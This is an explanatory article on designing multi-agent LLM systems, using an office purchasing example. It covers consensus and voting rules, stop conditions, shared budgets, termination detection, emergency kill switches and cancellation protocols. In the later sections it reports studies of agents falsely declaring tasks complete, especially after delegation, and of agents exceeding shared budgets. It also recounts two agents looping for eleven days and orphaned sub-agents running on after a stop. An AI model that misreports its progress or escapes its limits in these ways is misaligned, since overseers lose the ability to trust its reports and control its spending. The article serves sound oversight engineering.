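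| Arrangement | What settles the forecast | Brier score | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The last of three stages | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents | The average of three forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | One agent, after hearing three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | The forecasts after two rounds of criticism | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Agreement to within 5 percentage points, or three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

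None of the ten differences in accuracy between pairs of arrangements was statistically significant. Consensus came closest to being significantly worse than the others, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 markets would be enough to confirm that it is worse. The average and the orchestrator were so close in accuracy that even a million markets might not separate them. Costs differed far more clearly, with the orchestrator costing three times as much as averaging, though a harness that reused more of its text could narrow the gap.

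No arrangement beat the market price, which scored 0.152 and was visible to all the agents. The agents had no web search, so they had little to add to what traders already knew. The test therefore shows how the arrangements handle shared information rather than how well agents find new facts under them.

Two markets show how agreement can go wrong. One was on whether the oil price would hit $100 in April, which it did. The pipeline had put the chance at 85 per cent, and the average and the orchestrator had both put it above 50, but debate ended at 12 per cent and consensus at 15. The other was on whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive an award nomination, which she did. Four arrangements put the chance between 83 and 87 per cent, while the consensus agents started from varied forecasts and settled on 35. Both markets are among the three with the largest disagreements, so they don't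 show how common the failure is. In the third, on an American football game, the pipeline went down to 25 per cent and was wrong, while the other four arrangements stayed at 50 for lack of evidence.

### When is agreement stable enough to act on?

If agents do discuss a question, the system needs a rule for deciding when they have agreed. Many systems run a fixed number of rounds and wait for every agent to respond in each one. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes committing to an answer once two of three agents have given it in two consecutive rounds. Suppose the agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then read each other's reasoning and answer 13, 17 and 13. The majority answer has changed, so the count starts again, and the system commits to 13 only if at least two agents give that answer in the third round.

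On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85 per cent when the system accepted the first majority and about 98 per cent when it required two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. In another test, with five agents and Olympiad problems, accuracy rose as the rule required more agents to agree, up to three, and then levelled off at about 43 per cent.

The system also cancels agents once their answers can no longer affect the decision. With three commercial models, the average time fell from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on the school problems and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on the Olympiad problems. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that of a system that waited for every agent. On the Olympiad problems, accuracy reached 47 per cent, against 18 per cent for the best single model. Discussion was therefore far more useful here than on the prediction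 markets, probably because an agent can check the steps of a mathematical argument, but nobody can check a forecast until the event.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the answers never get worse from one round to the next, provided that no agent does worse after seeing the others' answers. They tested that assumption by letting a strong and a weak model exchange reasoning. The weak model improved a great deal and the strong model's average accuracy held steady, but that average could hide individual cases where the strong model did worse. The consensus agents in the Reinsve case did settle on a poor forecast. Two rounds of agreement show that an answer has stopped changing, but it may still be wrong.

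### A majority can contradict itself

Voting has a further difficulty when a decision depends on more than one fact. Suppose the company may order chairs only if the supplier is on the approved list and the chairs meet the safety standard. Three agents report:

| | Supplier approved? | Chairs safe? | May the company order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
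| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Although each agent's views are consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The company has to decide beforehand whether its agents vote on the premises or on the conclusion, because otherwise whoever phrases the question could determine the answer.

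Whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion depends on whether it is worse to approve a bad order or reject a good one. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the order is permissible, a vote on the premises approves it 80.3 per cent of the time and a vote on the conclusion 70.5 per cent. If the supplier is approved but the chairs are unsafe, a vote on the premises wrongly approves the order 9.3 per cent of the time and a vote on the conclusion 6.9 per cent. Voting on the conclusion is more cautious here because an agent that doubts either premise votes against the order, and the company may prefer that for a safety check. Voting on the premises, however, records which facts the decision rests on, so anyone can check them later.

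### Keeping "unknown" as an answer

A vote produces an answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the doubt on record until the system has to act. Their main test concerns how urgently to repair flaws in software. Three agents, running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, read the same security advisory and fill in five fields, one of which is whether attackers have a working method. The procedure then runs as follows:

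1. In each field, an agent enters a definite value, "unknown" if the evidence is silent, or "conflicting" if the evidence contradicts itself.
2. A single agent with the right to write to the shared record merges the three reports. It keeps a value if all three agree and otherwise enters "conflicting".
3. A program fills the unresolved fields with every possible combination of values and looks up what the written policy prescribes for each.
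4. If every combination leads to the same action, the program authorises it. Otherwise it abstains.

Disagreement about a fact blocks an action only when the answer could change whether the agents should take it. If an office needs chairs within ten days, the agents can order them while disagreeing about whether delivery will take five days or eight, but not while disagreeing about whether the chairs are safe.

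In one test case, two agents reported that a working attack was confirmed and the third entered "unknown". A majority vote recorded "confirmed", and the policy prescribed an immediate repair. When the program kept the disagreement instead, the possible values led to three different actions, so it abstained, which was the correct result.

Shan and colleagues replayed the same recorded reports for 36 cases under five merge rules. The system should have abstained in 12 cases and acted in 24:

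| Merge rule | False authorisations (of 12) | Acted where it should act (of 24) | Handled correctly (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep disagreement | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Use one agent's report | 3 | 19 | 27 |
| Last writer wins | 2–4 | 19–22 | 27–29 |
| A lone definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 21 | 26 |

The results for "last writer wins" depended on the order in which the reports arrived. Seven of the 12 cases led to a false authorisation in at least one order, but none did in all six possible orders. In a live system, safety would depend on which agent finished last.

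The comparison with majority voting is closer. Majority voting handled one more case correctly overall, and the difference in false authorisations comes from a single case. Neither difference is statistically significant. The rule that preserves disagreement withheld four actions that majority voting authorised, of which two were right and two were wrong. The zero partly results from the test's design, because the policy that the program applies also determined which cases should have ended in abstention.

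Shan and colleagues also prove, independently of the sample, that a merge rule that keeps more disagreement can never authorise more actions. Leaving more values open can only add to the actions the policy might prescribe. A designer can therefore tell in advance which of two such rules is more cautious.

Other experiments tested the parts of the procedure separately. Labels such as "unknown" had no effect by themselves. Without the final check, the system answered all 24 questions that it should have left open, and with the check it abstained on all of them. A model chose the right action in 24.2 per cent of runs without a written policy and in every run with it. A program that applied the policy mechanically was also right every time.

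When agents abstain, someone has to deal with the undecided cases. Majority voting left 15 of the 36 cases undecided, while keeping disagreement left 19, which was more than the office manager could review. The company could reserve the procedure for expensive or dangerous decisions, or have an agent look for the missing fact before it asks a human.

The procedure also does not detect shared errors. If all three agents misread the certificate in the same way, the record shows no disagreement and the program authorises the order. Shan and colleagues recommend a separate check of the evidence. For example, the company could ask the laboratory that issued the certificate to confirm it, which would add information that a fourth agent reading the same document could not.

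### Does a central agent stop errors from spreading?

A single decider can also catch mistakes before they reach the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator.

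These factors don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. They are estimates, drawn from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing the failures of coordination caused. The success rates were much closer together:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 |
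| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Debating peers | 47.7% | 0.98 |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates for a small team. Suppose three agents each do one part of a job, each fails 10 per cent of the time, and any failure makes the whole job fail. The job then fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. This ratio can't exceed the number of agents, however small the individual failure rate. An orchestrator that caught 60 per cent of the errors would reduce the job's failure rate to 11.5 per cent, so central checking can still be useful.

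The independent teams in the experiment also didn't vote. The software joined their outputs without comparing them. The teams' poor results are evidence against using unchecked work, but they don't show whether an orchestrator is better than a majority vote or an average. Peers who checked each other's work by debating did about as well as teams with an orchestrator.

The task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. An orchestrator raised the success rate by 80.8 per cent relative to a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel. It lowered the rate by 50.3 per cent on a Minecraft planning task in which each step depended on the last. All of the models dated from 2025 or earlier. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a later test, concludes that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design.

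The reports that other agents send to a central agent also have to fit in its context. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses this limit as N × m ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of each report, and W is the size of the central agent's context. A central agent with room for 200,000 tokens can read 50 reports of 4,000 tokens each. If there are more reports, they have to be shorter or the central agent misses some of them.

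*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) avoids this bottleneck by using a shared workspace instead of a central agent. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4 per cent, and adding an eighth that failed at every step did not change the score. But the eighth agent produced only error messages, so it published nothing. An agent that published confident mistakes would be a harder test, because the healthy agents build on what they find in the workspace.

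## When should an agent, or the whole system, stop by itself?

A stop condition is a test that, when met, ends or pauses the work of an agent or of the whole system. For example, agents debating a question can stop once their agreement has lasted two rounds. A purchasing agent needs other tests, because it may have to stop when the chairs it ordered have arrived, when its money has run out or when a manager hasn't replied.

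These situations call for different responses. Ending a task closes it permanently. Pausing it keeps the agent's context and records so that the agent can resume later. When a task is escalated, it usually pauses until someone has decided.

| Stop condition | What to measure | Who measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task verified complete | Evidence for each required result | The harness, or an agent that didn't do the work | End |
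| Budget or time spent | Turns, tokens, dollars or minutes | The harness | End or pause, with a list of unfinished work |
| No progress | Change in the result over the last few steps | The harness | End if the result is usable, otherwise escalation |
| Repeated errors | Failures of the same action in a row | The harness | Pause, then escalation |
| Expired authority | The agent's grant and every grant above it | The gateway in front of the tools | Pause until someone renews the grant |
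| Hazard threshold crossed | A quantity linked to harm, such as money paid out in an hour | Software the agent can't change | Pause, then escalation |
| Missing approval | Time since the request | The harness | The default outcome, or escalation to someone else |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five exit conditions for an agent's loop and counts only one of them, a verified goal, as success. It also distinguishes errors that retrying can't fix, such as a missing password. An agent should stop at the first such error instead of waiting for three in a row.

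Agents usually stop without having succeeded, so they should report why they stopped. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (2026) describes sub-agents that do this. After each attempt, a sub-agent checks, in order, whether it has direct evidence that answers its question, whether it has used up its permitted attempts, and whether any workable alternative is left. Whichever check ends the loop, the final answer includes both the sub-agent's results and the obstacles it met.

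Lack of progress is the hardest condition to measure. The *Guide* suggests comparing fingerprints of an agent's last three outputs, since identical ones mean that the agent is repeating itself. But an agent that rewords the same message produces a new fingerprint each time. Another signal is that the agent's edits keep getting smaller. Two agents in a reactive loop could pass both tests, because each keeps writing new, full-length replies to the other. A measure taken from the task itself, such as how much money a sourcing agent's last round of searching saved, is harder to satisfy without making progress.

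### Combining conditions

A good default is to join tests of success with "and" and limits with "or". For the chairs, this gives:

stop = (received AND paid AND recorded) OR turns used ≥ 100.

The wrong connective can make agents stop too early or too late. If the rule were "received OR paid", the agents could close the request after paying for chairs that never came. If it were "received AND 100 turns used", they would go on working after the chairs had arrived.

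The same choice arises when two checkers judge whether a task is complete. Suppose each one wrongly passes 10 per cent of unfinished tasks and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of finished ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before the system stops, only 1 per cent of unfinished tasks pass, but the system rejects 9.75 per cent of finished ones. If either checker is enough, the system rejects only 0.25 per cent of finished tasks, but 19 per cent of unfinished ones pass. Under either rule, adding the second checker makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common.

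Several stop conditions may also hold at once, so they need an order of precedence. If the last invoice for a request arrives with a new bank account number, the hazard has to take precedence over finishing the task. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) instead orders its tests by how much computation they need, with the check of the answer's quality after the lighter tests. The last test is a fail-safe that no setting can turn off, which makes it possible to prove that the loop ends. Such a proof assumes that each step ends. If a supplier's website never responds, the harness never reaches the next test, so each tool call needs its own time limit.

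### A specification for the purchasing system

The table below gives the purchasing system a full set of stop conditions. Where two apply at once, the higher row prevails.

| Applies to | Stop when | Who measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders and payments | More than 5 orders in an hour, OR a payment has been missing from the ledger for 10 minutes | Harness | Pause; the finance manager decides |
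| One payment | The supplier's account number has changed, OR the invoice is a duplicate | Harness | Pause; the finance manager decides |
| One agent | Its grant or any grant above it has expired, OR someone has revoked one | Gateway | Pause; the delegator may renew the grant |
| One request | (Goods received AND invoice paid AND ledger updated) OR (request withdrawn AND nothing on order or owed) | Harness, from the employee's receipt, the bank and the ledger | End |
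| One request | All agents together have used 100 turns OR $150 of computing | Shared counter | Pause; the office manager decides |
| One request | The office manager hasn't answered a request above the agents' limits in two working days | Harness | End; buy nothing and tell the employee |
| One order | The supplier's website has failed three times in a row | Harness | Pause; the coordinator asks the supplier whether an order went through |
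| One search | The agent has a valid quote AND the last round saved less than $20 | Harness, from the quotes | End; the quote goes to the coordinator |
| One search | Five rounds OR one hour | Harness | End with the best valid quote; if there is none, the coordinator decides |

In the earlier search for chairs, the third round cost $20 and found an offer of $2,075, only $15 below the previous one. The search now ends there. The agent has still wasted $5 on that round, because it couldn't know the saving in advance. No stop condition can rule out that a fourth round would have found chairs for $1,900, but the company has decided not to pay for that round.

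A pause also needs a rule for resuming. While an agent waits for the office manager, the quote may lapse, the budget may go to another request or the employee may withdraw the request. The harness should check the price, the authority to spend and the request again before the agent continues.

The $150 limit covers all agents together, because two full searches of five rounds each would cost $200.

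### Why a limit on each agent doesn't limit the system

The total grows quickly once agents can start other agents. Suppose each agent has a limit of 20 turns, where a turn is one call to the model together with any tool calls it leads to. Each agent may also start three others, down to three levels below the first. The system can then contain

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents,

which can take 40 × 20 = 800 turns. At 50 cents a turn, someone who reads "20 turns" in the settings might expect to pay at most $10, but the bill could reach $400. One more level would allow 121 agents and 2,420 turns. If the harness also restarts every failed agent once with a fresh limit, both totals double.

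Runaway costs occur in practice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are.

The remedy is one budget for the whole tree of agents. With a budget of 100 turns, the coordinator could keep 10 and give 30 to each of its three sub-agents. Each of those could keep 6 and give 8 to each of its own three, and each of these nine could keep 2 and give 2 to each of its own three, which makes 27 agents at the lowest level. The total is then 10 + 18 + 18 + 54 = 100 turns, and the agents can't exceed it however they behave. But two turns are barely enough to run one search and report the result, so a shared budget gives a sensible coordinator a reason to start fewer agents, which separate limits on each agent do not.

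Alternatively, all the agents can share one counter, which the harness reduces before every model call, but then one looping agent can use up the turns meant for the others. If the limit is 100 turns, the harness itself has to refuse the 101st, because Heng's agents usually exceeded a shared budget even when they could see the running total.

The coordinator needs a few turns in reserve so that it can still report what the system has done when the system reaches its limit. The harness also needs a rule for what happens to an agent's sub-agents when that agent stops. Without one, if a coordinator reaches its limit while three sub-agents are still searching, they may keep spending money on quotes that nobody will read.

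### What common frameworks do by default

Many developers never set such limits and rely on whatever their framework provides. Three widely used ones differ in what they count as well as in the number:

| Framework | What it counts | Default limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (JavaScript version) | Super-steps | 25 | Error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | Error, or a fallback answer if the developer has written one |
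| Claude Agent SDK | Turns or dollars | None | Error result, possibly with no final answer |

LangGraph can run several agents in parallel within one super-step. LangChain, the company behind it, documents a way to start one worker for each item on a list, all in the same super-step. So 27 workers that start together use one of the 25 super-steps, as a single worker would.

OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding the turn limit raises an error. The default limit is ten turns, according to a copy of the software's interface published by Tessl, which collects documentation for coding agents. When one agent hands the conversation over to another, both share the limit because the same loop continues. But OpenAI counts a model call and its tool calls as a single turn, so if one of those tools is an agent, the caller's count rises by only one, however long that agent runs.

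The loop in the Claude Agent SDK has no limit unless the developer sets one, and runs until the model finishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that repairs a program in three turns and uses a fourth to report that all the tests pass. With a limit of three turns, the agent would repair the program, but the run would end in an error with no report. A harness that treats every such error as a failed task might then start a second agent on work that is already done.

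Frameworks can also pause a run. OpenAI's can wait until a person approves a tool call, but its guide sets no deadline for the approval, so a company that wants a default decision after two working days has to add its own timer. LangGraph can resume a run from a saved state, but the run fails if a developer has since removed or renamed the step that was due next.

These limits are only a backstop. Normally, a run ends when the model signals that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 well-known frameworks, not a random sample, and found that 13 stop on such a signal and three on the software's own rules. The documentation of the other was unclear. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the signal is text of the expected type without a tool call. A model that writes "I'll now ask the second supplier" but doesn't make the call would therefore end the run.

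### How to tell that everyone has finished

A system of several agents may still have work to do when every agent looks idle. Suppose the sourcing agent sends a draft order to the compliance agent and goes idle. The harness checks the compliance agent, which is idle because the message hasn't arrived yet, and then the other two agents, which are idle as well. If the harness then shuts the system down, nobody will review the order.

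The system has finished only when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. Computer scientists worked out how to detect this in the 1980s, long before language models. One method, which Huang published in 1989, uses credit. The coordinator starts with a credit of 1. Whenever an agent sends a message, it attaches half of its credit, and whoever reads the message receives that credit. An agent that goes idle returns all its credit to the coordinator. Here is how this works with three agents:

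| Event | Coordinator | Sourcing agent | Compliance agent | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coordinator sends the request and goes idle | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The sourcing agent reads it and sends a draft order | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The sourcing agent goes idle and returns its credit | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The compliance agent reads the draft and sends a refusal | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
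| The compliance agent goes idle and returns its credit | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| The sourcing agent reads the refusal, deletes the draft, goes idle and returns its credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the fourth event, all three agents are idle, but the coordinator holds only 3/4 of the credit, so a quarter has not yet been returned. The method works because the credit in each row adds up to 1, and every busy agent and every message carries some of it. When an idle coordinator holds the full 1, no other agent is busy and no message is in transit. Slow returns can delay this result but can't produce it too early.

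An older method, by Dijkstra and Scholten, uses acknowledgements. When a message wakes an agent, the agent acknowledges it only after going idle and receiving acknowledgements for everything it sent. It acknowledges any other message immediately. In the example, the sourcing agent can't acknowledge the coordinator's request until the compliance agent has acknowledged the draft, and the compliance agent can't do that until the sourcing agent has acknowledged the refusal. The coordinator therefore receives its acknowledgement last. This method doubles the number of messages, which matters in a system like OpenAI's mathematics effort, with 2.7 million messages. With credit, an agent that reads ten messages before going idle returns credit only once.

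Neither method can detect that the work has ended if a message is lost or an agent crashes, because the missing credit or acknowledgement never comes back. A company therefore also needs a time limit. Reaching it should trigger a pause and an investigation, since the work may be unfinished.

Language-model agents add some complications. An agent that has set itself a reminder for 15:00 isn't idle in the required sense, because it can wake up without a message, so the harness has to treat the reminder as a message in transit. The harness has to do the same with notes that agents leave for each other in a shared document. A supplier who has promised to reply by email holds no credit, so the system can appear to have finished while an order is still open.

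Even a correct result shows only that activity has stopped. If the agent buying chairs and the agent buying monitors are deadlocked, both are idle and no messages are in transit. The method would report that the system has finished, although the office has neither chairs nor monitors. The purchasing system therefore closes a request only after checking the goods, the payment and the ledger.

### How often do agents stop at the wrong time?

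The most-cited evidence comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,642 records of multi-agent systems, built with seven frameworks, working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The researchers defined 14 types of failure, and three people independently used the definitions to label 15 of the records. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full set.

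Three of the 14 types concern stopping:

| Type of failure | Meaning | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | An agent redoes work that is already complete | 15.7% |
| Unaware of stop conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should end | 12.4% |
| Premature ending | The agents end before they have met the goal or exchanged the information they need | 6.2% |

Together these make up about a third of the failures. If repeated steps count as going on too long, going on too long was roughly four and a half times as common as ending too early. The figures are shares of failures, not of runs, so repeated steps account for 15.7 per cent of failures. The high agreement covers only the 15 records that people labelled.

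The models came from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, along with the open-weight Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, and all are now well out of date. The failures also depend on how the agents are arranged. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these 14 types with failures among agents that act for different principals and keep their own private context. It finds no equivalent of repeated steps among those agents, because that failure requires a shared process. Two such agents could still keep answering each other, but that is a different failure and needs a different test.

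Wang and colleagues tested newer models on a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with phone and internet problems. They required the agent to label each reply with the stage the task had reached, then compared the label with the actual state of the simulated equipment. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 were right in at most 11.5 per cent of their mid-task reports, but in more than 87 per cent once the task was complete. In most of their wrong reports, the models that were least accurate mid-task named a stage they had already passed, and in 10 to 18 per cent they announced completion too early.

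GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It was always right in mid-task, but after completion it recognised that the task was complete in only 48.1 per cent of its reports. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. A harness that relied on these reports would keep finished agents running. The models may have been cautious, since many of the reports after completion came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its labels in a data format that the benchmark's strict reader rejected, so a harness with that reader would have received no usable reports from it.

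### Letting an agent judge its own work

In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the job done, and the software stopped without comparing the measurement with the requirement.

Delegation seems to make such mistakes much more likely. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was as incomplete as before, but the share of replies that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models. They made both changes together, so the rise doesn't show the effect of delegation alone. One plausible explanation is that the models used "completed" to mean "my part is over". An orchestrator is in this position whenever it hands over a step, so its report of completion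 shouldn't end the request while a sub-agent still has work.

How an agent signals that it has finished also matters. Agents that had to end with a special marker had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. The two groups had different instructions, so the marker may not explain the whole gap. But of the runs that required a marker, 22.7 per cent ended because it was missing, and only 1.6 per cent ended because of a false report of completion. A harness that finds no readable signal would do better to ask the agent again than to treat this as a stop.

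Having an agent check its own work before it stops may add little. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built 288 cases in which an agent was about to finish with a fault, such as a missing answer or evidence about the wrong item. A self-check let the agent stop in 252 of them. A separate language model that read the full record let it stop in 56, but also wrongly blocked it from stopping in 18 of 36 tasks that were complete.

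In Liu's alternative, a program replaces language models in judging whether the work is finished. Before the work starts, someone lists the answers the task requires. To finish, the agent must submit each answer with a reference to the evidence and the calculation it used. The program checks that the evidence exists, comes from a successful tool call and concerns the right item and dates, and then repeats the calculation. For the chairs, the agent would have to cite a delivery record for this order and an invoice for $2,075, and a delivery record for last month's desks would fail. The check rejected all 288 faulty endings and accepted all 36 correct ones. However, Liu designed the faults to match requirements that the program checks, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that it would catch faults nobody thought of.

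Liu also had agents continue from 66 unfinished and 66 finished starting points. With an existing completion checker, 40 of the unfinished runs ended too early and 26 reached a properly supported answer. With the evidence check, none ended too early and 31 reached a properly supported answer. The other 35 did not reach one within the limit of four decisions, so preventing a false ending often left the task unfinished. The check added about 0.9 turns and a quarter of a cent per run, or less than one cent for each early ending it prevented. The tasks were synthetic look-ups and calculations, and the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

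The program can only check records. If an employee signs for ten boxes without opening them and two are empty, the records are still in order and the request closes. A person would have to look inside the boxes. Suppose an inspection takes $3 of an employee's time and one completion report in ten is false. If a false report on an order of chairs would cost the company $200, the expected loss without an inspection is $20, so it is worth opening the boxes. If a false report on a box of pens would cost $10, the expected loss is $1, so the company should let the agent stop without an inspection.

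## Who can stop the agents from outside, and what happens then?

Built-in stop conditions catch only the problems somebody anticipated. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an account of a research system in which two of the four agents sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a bill for $47,000 arrived. Anyone who had noticed would have needed a way to stop the agents from outside.

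"Stopping" an agent can mean four different things:

| Action | What the agent loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Its next step | Its context, its authority and its unfinished work |
| Cancel a task | One piece of work | The agent and its authority for other work |
| Revoke authority | The right to act through tools | The running program, which can still report what it was doing |
| Shut down | Its computing | Whatever the harness has saved |

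None of these implies the others. If the harness shuts down the coordinator, the agents it started keep their authority. If the gateway revokes a sourcing agent's authority, the agent can still run up computing costs by retrying an order that the gateway refuses every time.

### An emergency stop in the purchasing system

At 14:00 on a Thursday, the finance manager learns that a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account and is sending out altered invoices. The manager presses the stop button. At that moment:

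- a sourcing agent has offered a supplier $1,200 for desks, and the supplier can accept until 17:00;
- a helper of that agent is comparing prices on another supplier's website, where it has an open login;
- the payments agent has told the bank to pay $2,075 for the chairs, but the bank hasn't confirmed the payment and the ledger doesn't show it.

The signal stops the coordinator but no other agent. The sourcing agent and its helper are now orphans, sub-agents that keep running after the agent above them has stopped. They still send their results to the coordinator, which no longer reads them, and the helper can still place an order within its grant.

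Passing the signal down the tree may also miss some agents. If the sourcing agent starts a second helper just after the harness lists all the agents, the new helper isn't on the list. The harness should therefore close the gateway first, so that no agent can use a tool or start another agent, and then stop the agents one by one.

Closing the gateway doesn't cancel cached credentials, which are logins or tokens that a program has stored for reuse. The supplier's website doesn't check logins with the company's gateway, so any program that kept a copy can go on ordering. Someone has to end the session at the supplier or change the password. Short lifetimes help because a login that lasts 15 minutes will expire by 14:15 even if nobody cancels it.

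Many systems automatically restart a program that has crashed, which can undo the stop. If the software treats the stopped coordinator as crashed and restarts it at 14:05, the system will be buying again while the finance manager is still on the phone to the bank. The stop therefore has to be a stored setting that the harness checks at start-up and before every action. Hemingway keeps such a setting outside the agent, where the agent can't change it. The sample code lets the agent continue if the setting is missing, although Hemingway recommends controls that fail closed, so that the agent stops if the harness can't read the setting. Failing closed is safer for agents with access to a bank account, but a fault in the setting then halts all purchases.

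The $1,200 offer still stands after the agents have stopped. Withdrawing it is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the supplier accepted at 13:59, it is too late to withdraw the offer, and the company has to cancel the order for a 20 per cent fee of $240. Either way, someone needs authority to act, and the stop has removed every agent's authority. The company could prepare a clean-up grant that lets a person or a freshly started agent withdraw offers and cancel orders, but not make purchases or payments.

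Nobody knows yet whether the payment went through, so nobody can choose a compensating action for it. Sending it again might pay the supplier twice. As with any uncertain order, the harness should keep the $2,075 reserved, and someone should ask the bank.

A stopped system is therefore in a safe state, meaning the company can leave it without further harm, only when every agent is off, no offers are open, money for uncertain payments remains reserved, and a named person has the list of unfinished work. Switching off only some agents can be worse than leaving them all on. If the compliance agent stops while the sourcing agents continue, the harness must hold every order, or the orders will go unchecked.

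### How abruptly should the system stop?

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for machinery. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine reaches a controlled stop, then removes it. Category 2 also uses a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterward. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

For an agent, "power" means both computing and the authority to act. A category 0 stop would close the gateway and end every program at once. It suits an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions. A category 1 stop would first let the agents withdraw their offers and save their records, which suits a planned shutdown or a fault that will do no harm in the next few minutes. Category 2 is like a pause, such as waiting for the office manager's approval.

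Suppose an immediate stop leaves a 50 per cent chance that the supplier accepts the desk offer before anyone withdraws it. The expected cost is half of $240, or $120. A controlled stop avoids this cost but lets the agents keep their authority for two more minutes, during which a compromised agent could lose the company $2,500. The immediate stop is cheaper if the chance that an agent is compromised exceeds 120 ÷ 2,500 = 4.8 per cent. With altered invoices in circulation, the finance manager should assume the chance is higher than that. If the agents can use only the clean-up grant during those two minutes, a controlled stop becomes attractive again.

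The comparison with machinery is limited, because a saw soon stops turning once its power is cut, but stopping the agents doesn't stop the bank and the supplier from carrying on with whatever the agents started.

### What the protocols promise

Some of the work may be running on other companies' computers, where the harness can only ask for a stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends, but doesn't require, that a server (the program that provides a tool) stop work on a cancelled request, release its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

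When an agent and a server communicate over the web, closing the connection counts as cancellation. This helps with orphans, because when a coordinator crashes, it automatically cancels the requests it was waiting for. But a brief network fault can also cancel a purchase halfway through.

A cancellation may also arrive after the work is complete. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's side should ignore any response to a request it has cancelled. If that response confirms an order, the company has an order it doesn't know about. The harness should at least record late responses and check with the supplier about any order that was in progress.

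*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) sets separate rules for longer jobs. A server can answer a request with a task number, which the agent then uses to ask for the result. Cancellation is "cooperative", meaning the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but needn't stop the work, and a cancelled task may still end as completed. The agent's side may delete all its records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation request.

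Closing the connection doesn't stop such a task, because the server has already answered the original request. The extension also has no command for listing tasks. Chang and McCaffrey explain that many servers couldn't tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list might expose one caller's tasks to another. But without a list, a coordinator that crashes before saving its task numbers can't find the tasks to cancel them.

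Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for passing tasks between agents built by different companies. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes its cancel operation as cancelling a task in progress and returning the task. An apparently earlier definition, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, says that the caller should expect no more updates about the task "if supported". Support varies, and Agno's *Cancel Team Task*, from the documentation for a tool for building agents, excludes teams of agents that run remotely from cancellation.

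The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that may be opaque to one another. If a supplier's agent has passed part of the job to a third company, the buyer may have no way to see this or check that the third company has stopped. The Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules also don't require a server to pass on a cancellation. An emergency stop across companies therefore depends on the contracts between them.

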